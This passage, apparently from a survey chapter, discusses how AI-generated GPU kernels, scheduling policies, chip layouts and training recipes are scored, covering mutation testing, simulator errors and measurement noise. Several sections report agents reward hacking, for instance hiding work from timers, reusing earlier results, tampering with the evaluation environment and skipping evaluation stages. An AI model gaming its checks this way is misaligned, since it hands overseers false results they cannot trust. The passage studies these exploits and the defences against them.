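The bound also helps detect false scores. If a kernel's measured time is below the bound, either the bound is wrong or the kernel did not do the work. The proven limit on Georgiev and colleagues' first problem similarly made AlphaEvolve's false scores easy to recognise. A legitimate kernel can occasionally beat the bound, because NVIDIA computes it from the size of the data and ignores shortcuts that depend on the data's values.

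### Measuring the gate with deliberate faults

Each of these repairs followed an exploit that someone had noticed. To measure how much a gate misses overall, Du and colleagues adapted *mutation analysis*, a fifty-year-old method for evaluating test suites. It introduces small faults into a correct program, one at a time, and counts how many of the faulty versions the tests reject.

They began with correct kernels for 188 KernelBench tasks and applied 124 rewriting rules, which produced 10,303 altered versions. Some did not compile and others behaved like the original, so the team counted a version as faulty only if they had found a valid input on which it gave a wrong answer. That left 7,384 faulty kernels, of which the official check missed 1,248, or 16.9 per cent.

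| Kind of fault | Example | Detectable faults | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A minus in place of a plus | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Reading along the wrong axis of a table | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Choosing the wrong element when two tie for the maximum | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Skipping the leftover elements at the end of an array | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | Removing a point where threads wait for each other | 400 | 27.8% |
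| Precision | Storing a result in 16 bits instead of 32 | 271 | 78.6% |

Random inputs expose most arithmetic faults because an error such as a wrong sign changes nearly every output. Boundary faults go undetected because the official input sizes usually divide evenly into blocks, in which case the code for leftover elements never runs. Precision faults go undetected because the tolerance is loose. The figure of 78.6 per cent mostly reflects one rule, storing the result in 16 bits, which accounts for 169 of the roughly 213 precision faults that the check missed. Most of those may not matter to a user who needs only two or three significant digits, unless an output exceeds 65,504, the largest number the usual 16-bit format can hold.

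These percentages do not estimate how many submitted kernels are wrong. Du and colleagues inserted the faults artificially into plain kernels written by a language model, which lack the elaborate structures of heavily optimised code. An agent would also make a different mix of errors. Removing a wait, dropping a boundary check or lowering numerical precision usually makes a kernel faster, so a search for speed would tend to select the kinds of fault that the official check misses most.

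The team then used the same data to choose better inputs. Two of these per task detected 98.0 per cent of the faults, compared with 83.1 per cent for the five official inputs. Usually one was an ordinary random input and the other targeted a weakness of that task. To check that they hadn't fitted the inputs to the known faults, they chose inputs using half of the faults and tested them on the other half, where two inputs caught 94.8 per cent.

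In an independent test, KernelBench-Verified, a repair of the official check, detected 8.5 percentage points more faults than the original. Its hidden inputs contributed 4.0 points and its tighter tolerance of 10⁻³ contributed 4.5. None of those inputs changes the size of the data, so the check still misses many boundary and indexing faults. Zhang and colleagues kept the sizes fixed on purpose because engineers legitimately specialise a kernel for a size they know in advance. A kernel that fails at other sizes is a false accept only if someone will call it at those sizes, so the task should state which sizes will be used.

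### Why harsher inputs reject correct kernels

Testing with larger and more unusual numbers catches more faults, but only up to a point, because it can also reject correct kernels. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. A kernel that subtracts first and then adds the 1 gets 1. Both orders are legitimate, and a GPU kernel gains much of its speed by reordering sums, but if one answer were the reference, a tolerance of about 0.01 would reject the other.

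A correct kernel can fail the official check when positive and negative terms in a sum cancel. The rounding error grows with the size of the terms, but the tolerance grows with the size of the result, which cancellation makes small. Du and colleagues found that a correct kernel adding 4,096 terms failed once they scaled inputs of mixed sign by more than about 300. With terms of the same sign, much larger numbers were safe because the result, and so the tolerance, grew along with the error. When they reconstructed a published method that tests kernels on random numbers spanning six orders of magnitude, it rejected correct kernels 107 times.

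Two of the whole-network tasks have no acceptable answer, so their scores are meaningless. PyTorch's own 32-bit output differs from its 64-bit output by more than the benchmark's tolerance, in one case by as much as 0.74, so the reference would fail its own test.

A better evaluator needs inputs and an error tolerance that are designed together. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026), a set of 722 kernels for ordinary processors and GPUs, allows an error that grows with the square root of the number of terms in a sum, because independent rounding errors partly cancel. It also includes repaired inputs for 201 kernels from older benchmarks. On some of the original inputs, numerical cancellation meant that no tolerance could accept valid reorderings of the calculation and still reject wrong outputs.

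Formal proof would remove the need to sample inputs. *LARK* (2026) uses the Lean proof checker for this. It notes that kernels with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times had passed KernelBench's checks. Proofs are still difficult for much of this code. According to *LARK*, one recent verifier proves equivalence only for kernels that treat each element separately, with one output per thread, which excludes softmax and matrix multiplication.

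### Exploits outside the output check

A kernel can give correct outputs and still get its score by exploiting the evaluation. When NVIDIA ran an agent on the SOL-ExecBench tasks, Lin and colleagues' evaluator flagged 14.5 per cent of the submissions for reward hacking. The three broad types of exploit were hiding work from the timer, reusing results from an earlier run, and tampering with the evaluation environment. In response, the team changed the inputs between runs, isolated each submission in its own process, checked that the timing functions were intact, and had a language model review the code. People also inspect any kernel before it becomes a new baseline, because new exploits still appear.

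These defences also reject some legitimate kernels. The evaluator bans a GPU feature that lets separate streams of work run at the same time, because agents had used it to hide work, and any legitimate kernel that uses the feature now fails. Lin and colleagues accept this because they expect most large-language-model kernels to gain little from it.

In *KernelAudit*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) examined how often existing evaluators get such decisions wrong. Their audit checks whether the outputs are correct, whether the kernel does the work itself when the task requires this, and whether the timer covers all the work. They applied it to 716 candidates and compared the results with six evaluators' decisions. Of the candidates that an evaluator accepted and the audit could decide, 51.7 to 66.9 per cent failed the audit, depending on the evaluator. The evaluators also rejected 5.2 to 12.2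 per cent of the 172 candidates that passed it.

The sample included candidates built as test cases, and a kernel could fail just for calling a library routine that the task prohibited. The failure rate of more than half is alarming, but it therefore does not mean that half of all accepted kernels give wrong answers. Using a prohibited routine matters when testing whether a model can write kernels, but someone who only wants a faster program may be happy with the library call.

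Stricter checking also leaves fewer kernels to choose from. Li and colleagues' audit approved a kernel for only 62 of 232 tasks (26.7 per cent). Of those 62 kernels, 60 were independently labelled clean, one was labelled unsafe and one was not reviewed. The six existing evaluators selected a kernel for 40.1 to 90.5 per cent of the tasks, but 15.1 to 40.5 per cent of their selections were unsafe. An engineer running a search could use the audit as the last stage of an evaluation cascade.

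Training needs reliable checks throughout. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, describe how the company Makora used kernel scores as a training reward. A wrong kernel earned 0. A correct one with speedup s earned

1 / (1 + e^(0.8 − s)).

This formula gives a reward of about 0.55 for matching PyTorch's compiler and 0.77 for running twice as fast, and the reward never exceeds 1. A fake 374-fold speedup would therefore get about 1.3 times the reward of an honest twofold speedup, rather than the 187 times it would get if the reward equalled the speedup. The cap reduces the incentive to cheat but doesn't remove it, so the company also analysed the code automatically and used a language model to look for exploits.

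After training, GPT-5 wrote a correct kernel on the first attempt for 77.0 per cent of tasks, up from 43.7 per cent. The share that beat PyTorch's compiler rose less, from 14.8 to 21.8 per cent. In Makora's full agent, which can try many versions, the model reached a mean speedup of 2.12. Makora reported these results itself, before KernelBench-Verified introduced stricter tests.

### How much of the running time a kernel can affect

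Suppose that the gate is sound and the timing is honest. The score still describes one operation, while the people paying for the GPUs want a whole model to run faster. Amdahl's law connects the two. If operation i takes a share sᵢ of the running time and a new kernel makes it σᵢ times faster, the fraction of the total time saved is

Σ sᵢ(1 − 1/σᵢ).

Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 wrote verified faster kernels for 22 of 56 single operations, with a median speedup of 1.235. Such a kernel saves 1 − 1/1.235, or 19 per cent, of the time its operation takes. If the operation accounts for 3 per cent of the model's running time, the whole model saves 0.57 per cent. If it accounts for 40 per cent, the saving is 7.6 per cent. (The paper puts the second figure at 9 per cent, which does not follow from its own formula.)

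To find realistic shares, they recorded how much time each operation took in seven workloads. They classed large matrix multiplications, convolutions and a well-known attention kernel as already optimal. They counted operations such as normalisation, softmax and table lookups as *addressable*, meaning a generated kernel could plausibly improve them.

| Workload | Already optimal | Addressable |
|---|---|---|
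| 70-billion-parameter language model, in use | 85.9% | 8.9% |
| 14-billion-parameter language model, training | 64.4% | 16.1% |
| 14-billion-parameter language model, in use | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| Recommender system, training | 32.5% | 41.9% |
| Image classifier, in use | 36.8% | 46.1% |
| Image classifier, training | 29.0% | 55.3% |
| Recommender system, in use | 37.4% | 58.2% |

Most of the remaining time went on copying and rearranging data, or on unclassified work. In the largest language model, four matrix-multiplication kernels took 82.8 per cent of the running time. Even if the addressable operations took no time, that model's running time would fall by only 8.9 per cent.

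A more realistic estimate also allows for tasks where the agent finds nothing faster. Agarwal and colleagues wrote 12 new tasks for the recommender system. GPT-5.6 improved on the baseline in five of them, with a median speedup of 1.552, which projects to a saving of 8.63 per cent across the whole system. They estimate a saving of 1.32 per cent for the large language model, assuming the same success as on the recommender tasks. With the success rate and speedup from KernelBench, the formula gives about 0.7 per cent. These savings are projections, because the team did not install the kernels and time the complete models.

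The shares also depend on which kernels count as already optimal. Agarwal and colleagues sorted kernels by name, without measuring how close each one came to the hardware limit, so some of those counted as optimal may still have room for improvement. The shares change over time, too. Ouyang and colleagues point out that FlashAttention, the fast attention kernel now common in language models, appeared five years after the architecture it serves and took another two years to reach a new generation of GPUs. During those years, attention would have counted as addressable. An agent may therefore be most useful when an architecture or chip is new and experts have not yet optimised its main operations.

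### Gains that survive better checks

Stricter gates remove many claimed speedups, but some large ones remain. One KernelBench task applies a formula called GELU to every number in a large array. PyTorch's version ran seven kernels in turn, each reading the whole array from memory and writing it back. GPT-5.5 combined them into one kernel that reads and writes the array once. Zhang and colleagues measured an 8.5x speedup with about half the memory, and the kernel passed all their hidden tests. TF32 made no difference because GELU involves no matrix multiplication. The best of the recommender kernels also combined steps, performing eight table lookups at once. It ran 6.9 times faster than the baseline and matched the reference exactly.

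Combining steps helps more when the arithmetic takes less time. With 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the fast matrix hardware by default, GPT-5.5's mean speedup on the short sequences was 1.63, compared with 0.85 at 32 bits. Matrix multiplication is faster at the lower precision, so the memory traffic that a combined kernel avoids accounts for a larger share of the total time. The comparison somewhat overstates the 16-bit advantage, because the mean covers only correct kernels and GPT-5.5 solved 84.5 per cent of the tasks at 16 bits, compared with 99 per cent at 32 bits.

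Similar methods work on ordinary processors. Budanaz and colleagues let agents score their code as often as they liked on one set of hidden inputs, then graded the final answer on another set. They counted a speedup only if a statistical test confirmed it. That precaution seems necessary, because they cite a re-examination of four other benchmarks that found only 6.11 per cent of the programs labelled as fast were significantly faster when timed again. The agents' code ran up to 5.0 times as fast as code produced by automatic parallelisation tools.

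The gains also carried over to another machine. Between 93 and 99 per cent of the answers without device-specific code remained correct there, and the speedups ranked similarly on the two machines, with a rank correlation of at least 0.84. Because the rankings did not match perfectly, an engineer choosing between two close candidates should time both on the machine that will run them.

An individual programmer can set up a simpler version of this loop. In *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries* (2026), Max Woolf describes asking agents to speed up Rust code. When he told Claude Opus 4.5 to make a library "as fast as it can be", it adjusted a few settings and stopped. He got better results after telling the agent to record the original times, make every benchmark at least 1.2 times faster, and continue until it ran out of ideas. His benchmarks covered several input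 sizes, because a change that helps with small data can slow down large data. Over several model releases, Woolf reports speedups of 2 to 20 times, depending on the type of program. The agent could see the benchmarks, and the only safeguard against tampering was an instruction in the prompt, so anyone who adopts such a library should check its outputs and time it on their own data.

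## Scheduling policies and chip layouts scored by a model of the real system

Unlike a GPU kernel, which an engineer can time on the processor that will run it, a scheduling policy or chip layout is scored with a simulator or a formula that predicts how the real system would behave. A company can't try thousands of policies on its live data centres or manufacture a chip for every candidate layout. *Frontier-Eng* (2026), a benchmark of 47 tasks, extends prediction-based scoring to other branches of engineering. Predictions are easy to run and repeat, but they leave things out, and the search may choose a candidate that scores well because of those omissions.

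### The scheduler in Google's data centres

Google's cluster manager, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. Each job needs processor capacity (CPU) and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processor cores are idle, no further job can use those cores, and engineers call them *stranded*. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for a rule that strands less capacity. The rule uses a job's requirements and a machine's free capacity to give that machine a priority for the job. Borg then picks the machine with the highest priority, while also considering other objectives.

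The rule AlphaEvolve found fits on one line. If c is the share of the machine's free CPU that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory, the priority is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 16 GB of memory. On a machine with 8 cores and 32 GB free, c and m are both 0.5 and the priority is −3. On a machine with 8 cores and 128 GB free, m is only 0.125 and the priority falls to −4.875. The job therefore goes to the first machine. On the second, it would have left 112 GB of memory free but only 4 cores to use it. The sum of the ratios c/m and m/c is smallest, at 2, when the job takes equal shares of the machine's free CPU and memory. The separate terms c and m favour machines with more free capacity.

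This task needs almost no correctness check, because Borg has already excluded the machines that can't run the job and even a bad rule produces a valid assignment. The score came from a simulator of Google's data centres, which used historical snapshots of workloads and capacity. Novikov and colleagues then tested the new rule on recent workloads that the search had not seen. It beat the rule then in production, so Google installed it across its whole fleet, where it recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources.

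Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results, which is much better evidence than a simulated gain alone. But these were Google's own measurements, and the white paper doesn't explain how Google separated the rule's effect from other changes in the fleet. The task was also easy to simulate, because working out whether a job fits on a machine is mostly arithmetic on numbers that Google already records. A policy whose merits depended on network congestion, for example, would need a more detailed model.

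### The Berkeley argument for automated search

*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues at UC Berkeley, 2025) argues that performance problems in computer systems suit this kind of search unusually well. The paper covers schedulers, load balancers, databases and networks, and gives four reasons for its claim.

1. It is easy to tell whether a candidate improves performance: run the system on representative workloads and compare it with the baseline.
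2. Candidates usually preserve correctness, or a program can check that they do. A load balancer must schedule every task it receives, for example, and a router must forward every packet.
3. The code that has to change is often small, so a person can read the winner.
4. Researchers in the field already use simulators, which makes it affordable to evaluate many bad candidates.

The potential scope is large. In a brief survey of leading conferences, more than a third of the papers had a performance algorithm as their main contribution.

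The first reason is the weakest because it assumes that someone has representative workloads and a way to run them. In most of the Berkeley studies, the candidates ran in a simulator instead of the real system, partly because the real code was too long for a language model's context window and partly because simulation can be orders of magnitude faster. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to build a simulator of an operating system or a database that is accurate and needs little compute.

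They also list problems poorly suited to the method. Improving a consensus protocol, which keeps many machines in agreement, involves changing several interacting components. The gate cannot reliably check arbitrary changes to a database query plan, because no program can decide in general whether two plans give the same answer. Some evaluations cost too much, such as training runs on thousands of GPUs. There is also little reason to use a language model if an existing solver can handle the problem directly.

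### Renting cheap machines and balancing experts

One of their case studies concerns *spot instances*, spare cloud machines that cost 60 to 90 per cent less than ordinary ones but may disappear at any time. A job has to finish by a deadline, and each move to a new machine takes some set-up time. The baseline was Uniform Progress, a policy from a prize-winning 2024 paper. Under this policy, a job that needs 10 hours of computing and is due in 20 should have done 3 hours of work after 6. A job that has fallen behind must use any spot instance available, or a full-price machine if there is none. This can waste a lot of time, because the job may switch to spot instances that disappear soon after they are set up.

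The agent's policy records how long spot instances have recently lasted. When it has time to spare and the supply looks unstable, it waits. When the deadline gets close, it moves to a full-price machine and stays there until the supply has recovered. The evaluator used the simulator from the 2024 paper and treated a missed deadline as a failure, however much money the policy saved.

The other study concerns *mixture-of-experts* models, language models that send each piece of text to a few specialised sub-networks, called experts. Some experts get more work than others, so the operator spreads them over several GPUs and rearranges them when demand shifts. The score averaged how evenly the work was spread and how quickly the program computed the new arrangement. The search started from an open-source program that took about half a second, while a proprietary version from an unnamed AI company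 took less than 20 milliseconds.

The agent reached the same balance faster by assigning the experts to GPUs in a zigzag. For example, if eight experts with loads of 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 share four GPUs, the program assigns the first four experts to GPUs 1 to 4 and the next four in reverse order, to GPUs 4 to 1. Every GPU then has a load of 9. Because the pattern is fixed, the program can compute all the positions at once instead of searching for the least busy GPU for each expert. The proprietary version also used a zigzag, but it isn't public, so the model is unlikely to have copied it.

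Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, repeated the studies with newer models and three open-source search systems.

| Task and baseline | *Barbarians at the Gate* | *Let the Barbarians In* |
|---|---|---|
| Spot instances, against Uniform Progress | 7% better savings on average, up to 16.7% on one trace; 5 hours, under $20 | 6% on average, up to 35% on one trace; 5 hours, under $30 |
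| Expert placement, against the proprietary program (about 19.5 ms) | 3.7 ms, 5 times faster; 5 hours, under $10 | 1.51 ms, 13 times faster; 5 hours, under $15 |

The costs leave out the hours or days researchers spent writing the prompts and evaluators. The papers are also inconsistent in places. The summary table in *Barbarians at the Gate* lists the expert-placement speedup as 2 instead of 5, and the one in *Let the Barbarians In* still has the older figures for spot instances.

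The gains in the table come from the best search system for each task. On the spot-instance task, Cheng and colleagues ran three search systems with two models each, three times per combination. Four of the six combinations produced policies that cost more on average than Uniform Progress, so someone who ran only one could easily have concluded that the method doesn't work. The test was also less strict than a fully held-out one, because the search received feedback on 30 per cent of the traces and the final figures are for the full set, which appears to include them.

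The faster expert-placement program saves about 18 milliseconds per rearrangement. An operator who rearranged the experts once a minute would save 0.03 per cent of each minute, so the speedup matters only if demand shifts much more often than that. The evaluator, a 168-line simulator, scores the balance and speed of the rearrangement but doesn't measure the effect on a complete service.

### What went wrong in the Berkeley searches

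In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng and colleagues sort the common failures into nine types, based on 420 traces that a language model judged.

| Stage | Failures |
|---|---|
| Running the candidate | Code that doesn't compile or fit the evaluator; exhausted time or budget |
| Searching | Settling too early on one idea; repeating similar ideas; random or contradictory edits |
| The finished algorithm | Ignoring a constraint; shallow changes, such as swapping one library call for another; overfitting; reward hacking |

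The evaluator catches the failures in the first row immediately. Those in the last row are more dangerous because the program runs and may score well. When the team searched for code that detects faults in a multi-agent AI system, some candidates skipped a stage of the evaluation and got high scores without doing the full task. In the spot-instance study, a search run on only one availability pattern produced policies that did worse on other patterns. More varied traces help with overfitting. To guard against reward hacking, the team recommends adversarial tests and several separate measures.

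Some searches failed to improve on the human design. An attempt to compress a model's weights reached a similar size but made the model's predictions 14.2 per cent worse. A search for a policy to schedule database transactions as they arrive only rediscovered the best published one, which the language model had probably seen in training.

Even with a sound simulator, someone must decide how to combine two objectives into one score. One task was to reorder a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier work. *Barbarians at the Gate* gave equal weight to the reuse rate and to 1/(1 + runtime), so cutting the runtime from 3 seconds to 1 was worth as much as raising the reuse rate by 25 percentage points. *Let the Barbarians In* changed the weights to 0.95 and 0.05, which made the same cut worth 1.3 points. With the same measurements, a different program can score highest under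 each formula.

### When a wrong simulator picks the right design

A simulator with large errors can still rank the candidates correctly. Let A and B be the true latencies of two policies, and a and b the errors that the simulator adds to them. The simulated difference is

(A + a) − (B + b) = (A − B) + (a − b).

A model of the real system ranks two policies correctly as long as its errors in scoring them differ by less than the policies' true scores do. Equal errors cancel, however large they are.

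*SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives a numerical example in which a service runs four copies of a language model and a policy decides which copy handles each request. The *load-only* policy picks the least busy copy. The *cache-aware* policy picks the copy that has already processed the most text matching the start of the request, so that it can reuse that work. The team used a simulator of the service as the reference and changed one calculation in a second version of it. The changed version rounds the amount of reusable text down to a multiple of 256 tokens (the units in which a language model reads text), although the specified system reuses text in blocks of 16 tokens.

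The table gives the latency within which 95 per cent of requests finish, in seconds.

| Workload | Policy | Reference | Altered simulator | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy traffic | Load-only | 0.703 | 1.050 | +0.347 |
| Heavy traffic | Cache-aware | 1.233 | 1.597 | +0.364 |
| Lighter traffic, longer shared openings | Load-only | 0.230 | 0.326 | +0.096 |
| Lighter traffic, longer shared openings | Cache-aware | 0.180 | 0.552 | +0.372 |

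Under heavy traffic, the altered simulator overstates the load-only policy's latency by almost half. But it adds nearly the same amount to both policies, so the gap between them only changes from 0.530 to 0.547 seconds, and the simulator still correctly ranks load-only first. In the lighter workload, the cache-aware policy reuses more text, so the rounding inflates its latency more, making its error 0.276 seconds larger than load-only's. This exceeds the cache-aware policy's true advantage of 0.050 seconds, so the altered simulator ranks the slower policy first.

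The same flaw was therefore harmless on one workload and decisive on another. To judge which situation applies, an engineer would do better to check which candidates use the part of the system that the simulator gets wrong, and how much they use it. A general accuracy figure, such as an average error of 10 per cent, would not show this.

Search makes this harder because it changes the set of candidates. A simulator may rank ten human designs correctly because none of them relies on its flaw, but a search through thousands may well find one that does. Hwang and colleagues note this risk for systems such as AlphaEvolve, which select candidates directly by score, but did not test it.

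### Whether language models can judge a simulator's errors

An agent that can read the simulator's code might notice such a flaw and correct for it. Hwang and colleagues tested this with 29 pairs of workloads. In each pair, the same altered simulator ranks the same policy first on both workloads, but the reference ranks it first on only one. A model that always follows the simulator gets one workload in each pair right and scores 50. A model that always rejects the simulator's choice and finds the right alternative also scores 50. To score higher, a model has to work out when the flaw makes the simulator's top choice wrong.

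The team used seven alterations and three kinds of design problem, each with four candidate policies. They tested thirteen models, three times on each problem. Each model could read the system's specification, the policies, the workload, and the simulator's code and predictions, but couldn't run anything. After it chose a policy, the team prompted it to review the choice and name any important limitation of the simulator.

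| Model | No simulator | Altered simulator | Reference simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 95 | 100 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 86 | 100 |
| The other eleven models | 20 to 37 | 49 to 67 | 90 to 100 |
| Always following the simulator | – | 50 | 100 |

Almost every model looks excellent with a sound simulator, because it only has to copy the simulator's top choice. When the simulator was altered, only GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol came near their results with a sound one. Several others did little more than follow the altered simulator. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right on 99 per cent of the problems where the simulator's choice was correct and on none of those where it was wrong.

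About a quarter of the responses that identified the flaw still chose the wrong policy. In one problem, the simulator ignored that several data transfers share a network connection, which made one policy look faster than it was. GPT-6.1 Sol estimated that the policy's latency would rise from 2.83 seconds to about 3.03. This was still faster than the nearest rival, at 3.465 seconds, so it kept the policy, which matched the reference answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash found the same flaw, claimed that it would cause severe congestion, and switched to the slower rival without calculating anything.

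Telling a model to look for flaws in a simulator can also make it reject the simulator's correct choices. When the team instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to check the simulator's code against the specification, it found the flaw in 166 of 174 responses, up from 112. It corrected 59 of the simulator's 87 wrong choices, up from 34, but kept only 60 of the 87 right ones, down from 76. Overall accuracy rose from 63 to 68 per cent. GPT-5.6 Luna also found more flaws when instructed, but its accuracy fell slightly.

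These conditions favoured the reviewer, because each problem had a single planted error that a careful reader could find by comparing the code with the specification. A real simulator has many omissions, and its documentation may share them. The reference is also a simulator, so the policy counted as correct in the study may not be the fastest on real hardware. The team ran one comparison of four policies on two real GPUs. The policy ranked first in both simulators was the best on one measure, but the results on another were too close to identify a winner.

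A strong model could still usefully review the last few candidates in a search, especially if it has to estimate the size of each error it reports. Measuring those candidates on the real system is safer where possible. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with a rough cost model, moving through increasingly detailed simulators and ending with the real system. The data-centre scheduler went through that last step. For a chip, the last step is manufacture, so designers have to rely on predictions for much longer.

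### The proxy cost of a chip layout

A block of a computer chip contains large components called *macros*, mostly memories, and many small logic gates called *standard cells*. Designers decide where each one goes and judge the layout by its timing (whether signals arrive within one tick of the clock), power and area. To measure these, they have to run the layout through a series of design tools that place the remaining cells, distribute the clock signal and route the wires. That can take many hours, which is too long for a search that tries thousands of layouts.

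Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, trained a neural network by reinforcement learning to place the macros one at a time. Google later named the system AlphaChip. It doesn't write code, but a coding agent that wrote placement programs would face the same choice of score. After the last macro, a simpler method placed clusters of standard cells, and the network received a reward equal to the negative of

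wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density,

where λ and γ are fixed weights. The *wire length* is an estimate. For each group of connected components, the program draws the smallest rectangle that contains them and takes half its perimeter. Three components at positions (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4) need a rectangle of 3 by 4, so their estimated wire length is 7. *Congestion* compares the wires likely to cross each part of the chip with the space available for them. *Density* measures how crowded the fullest areas are.

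It makes sense to reduce all three, since long wires slow signals and use power, and a crowded area may leave no room for wires. But the sum has no term for timing. For example, one layout might have 100 units of wire, with 12 on the slowest signal path, while another has 103 units, with 8 on that path. The first has less wire, but the second may allow a faster clock. The error differs between the two layouts, as it did between the routing policies, so it doesn't cancel when their scores are compared.

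### The dispute over Google's results

Mirhoseini and colleagues tested their main claim by running finished layouts through commercial design tools rather than relying on the proxy. They reported that in under six hours their method produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts on power, performance and area. Google used the layouts in its TPU chips. Because the TPU designs are proprietary, outsiders couldn't repeat the comparison.

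*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), by Andrew Kahng's group at UC San Diego, tried to test the method on public designs, using Google's released code and reconstructing the missing parts. The group found that simulated annealing, a decades-old search method that makes random changes and gradually accepts fewer bad ones, often reached a lower proxy cost than Google's system. A commercial placement tool usually gave better final results. The group also reported that the proxy cost correlated poorly with the final measures. *The False Dawn* (2023), by the chip-design researcher Igor Markov, criticised the original paper more broadly, objecting among other things that the method received starting positions from a commercial tool.

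Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego group had not run the method as published, because it had skipped the pre-training on earlier chip designs, used far less computing power and stopped training before it converged. They added that the public designs used older manufacturing technology than Google's chips, and pointed to AlphaChip's use in several generations of TPU.

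The objection about pre-training is serious, since learning from earlier designs was central to Google's claim, but the San Diego group couldn't reproduce that step without Google's proprietary designs. The use of the layouts in real chips shows that they were good enough to manufacture, but not that they were better than what a commercial tool or simulated annealing would have produced with the same time and computing power. A convincing test would compare finished layouts from each method, produced with equal time and computing power, on modern designs that anyone can inspect.

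The dispute about the network is partly separate from whether its score was a good one. If simulated annealing reaches a lower proxy cost, it is the better optimiser of that proxy, but its layouts may still be worse chips. A proxy that correlates weakly with chip quality among good layouts may still reliably reject terrible ones. Such a proxy is useful early in a search but unreliable at the end, when the remaining candidates are all decent and their order matters most.

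In *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024), Wang, Geng and colleagues introduced ChiPBench and used it to test six AI-based placement methods on 20 circuits, taking the results through an open-source set of design tools to a finished layout. Methods that did best on the intermediate measures could still produce layouts with unsatisfactory timing, power or area. A designer who uses such a proxy to search should therefore keep a varied group of layouts that score well on it and run all of them through the full tools, since the one with the best proxy score may not make the best chip.

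## Training recipes and agent set-ups with noisy scores

An agent that edits a language model's training script can run the real script after every change, whereas a chip designer has to rely on predictions. But the result varies from run to run because training starts from random numbers. Full training runs also cost too much to repeat hundreds of times, so the agent judges each edit by a short run.

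### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

In early 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who wrote *Verifiability*, released a small program of this kind called autoresearch, which needs one GPU, one editable file and one score. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) gives the task's rules, which produce the following loop.

1. The agent edits `train.py`, the file that contains the model's architecture, its optimiser and settings such as the learning rate.
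2. The script trains a small language model for five minutes.
3. Code in a separate file, which the instructions forbid the agent to change, measures the model's loss on validation text that it did not train on.
4. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version. A run that crashes or exceeds its time limit normally counts as a failure.

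The loss is measured in *bits per byte*, the number of bits the model would need to encode the validation text, divided by the text's length in bytes. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte, and these small models reach about 1. Garry's List points out that this measure doesn't depend on the model's vocabulary, so it allows fair comparisons between architectures. Comparing loss per token would be unfair because a model with longer tokens has fewer of them to predict.

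Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy left the agent running for two days, and it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. These improvements sped up the training of a larger model by 11 per cent.

Further gains are harder to find once a recipe is well tuned. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) ran the loop on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, and the loss fell from 0.998 to about 0.978 in 65 experiments. When they then started the loop from a recipe that their own team of agents had already improved to 0.9777, it accepted none of its next 100 edits. The team of agents accepted 7 of 93 and reached 0.9730, a reduction of less than half a per cent. With gains that small, it matters how much the score varies by chance.

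### How much improvement luck can produce

Suppose an agent tries 50 edits, none of which has any effect, and measures each one once. The noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 per cent of the loss. If Φ(z) is the chance that one measurement is less than z standard deviations better than the true value, the chance that all 50 are is Φ(z)⁵⁰. This equals one half when z is about 2.2, so the best of the 50 will probably look more than two standard deviations better than it is. Its average is

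∫ z × 50 × φ(z) × Φ(z)⁴⁹ dz ≈ 2.25,

where φ is the bell curve itself and the integral covers all values of z. Multiplying by 0.2 per cent gives an apparent gain of 0.45 per cent from edits that do nothing. More attempts increase it, but slowly.

| Useless edits tried | Average lead of the best, in standard deviations | Apparent gain if the noise is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.21% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.35% |
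| 50 | 2.25 | 0.45% |
| 700 | 3.14 | 0.63% |

These figures assume the agent knows the original recipe's loss exactly. If the agent measured that loss only once as well, the error in that measurement affects all 50 comparisons and can make every edit look better or worse than it is.

The same reasoning gives the number of useless edits the loop would keep. If the edits do nothing, the nth measurement is equally likely to rank anywhere among the first n, so it is the best so far with probability 1/n. The original recipe is the first measurement, so the loop keeps on average 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/51, or about 3.5, of 50 useless edits, and about 6 of 700. Karpathy's agent kept about 20, so luck is unlikely to explain them all, though some may have no real effect.

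When the loop keeps a useless edit, later candidates start from it, which *AutoLR* (2026) calls the "KEEP ratchet". A lucky score can also block real progress. If chance made the current recipe look 0.4 per cent better than it is, an edit that improves it by 0.3 per cent will usually be rejected. This may have contributed to the 100 rejections in a row, although Gao and colleagues attribute them to the agent repeatedly adjusting settings that were already close to their best values. They list one of their own system's seven gains as a "noise-floor recalibration" of the starting recipe, which suggests that it corrected the recipe's score without changing the recipe.

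Selecting by a noisy score still works if some of the edits have real effects. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this case. If the true effects have standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation e, the best of K candidates looks better than it is by an average of

e² × m / √(s² + e²),

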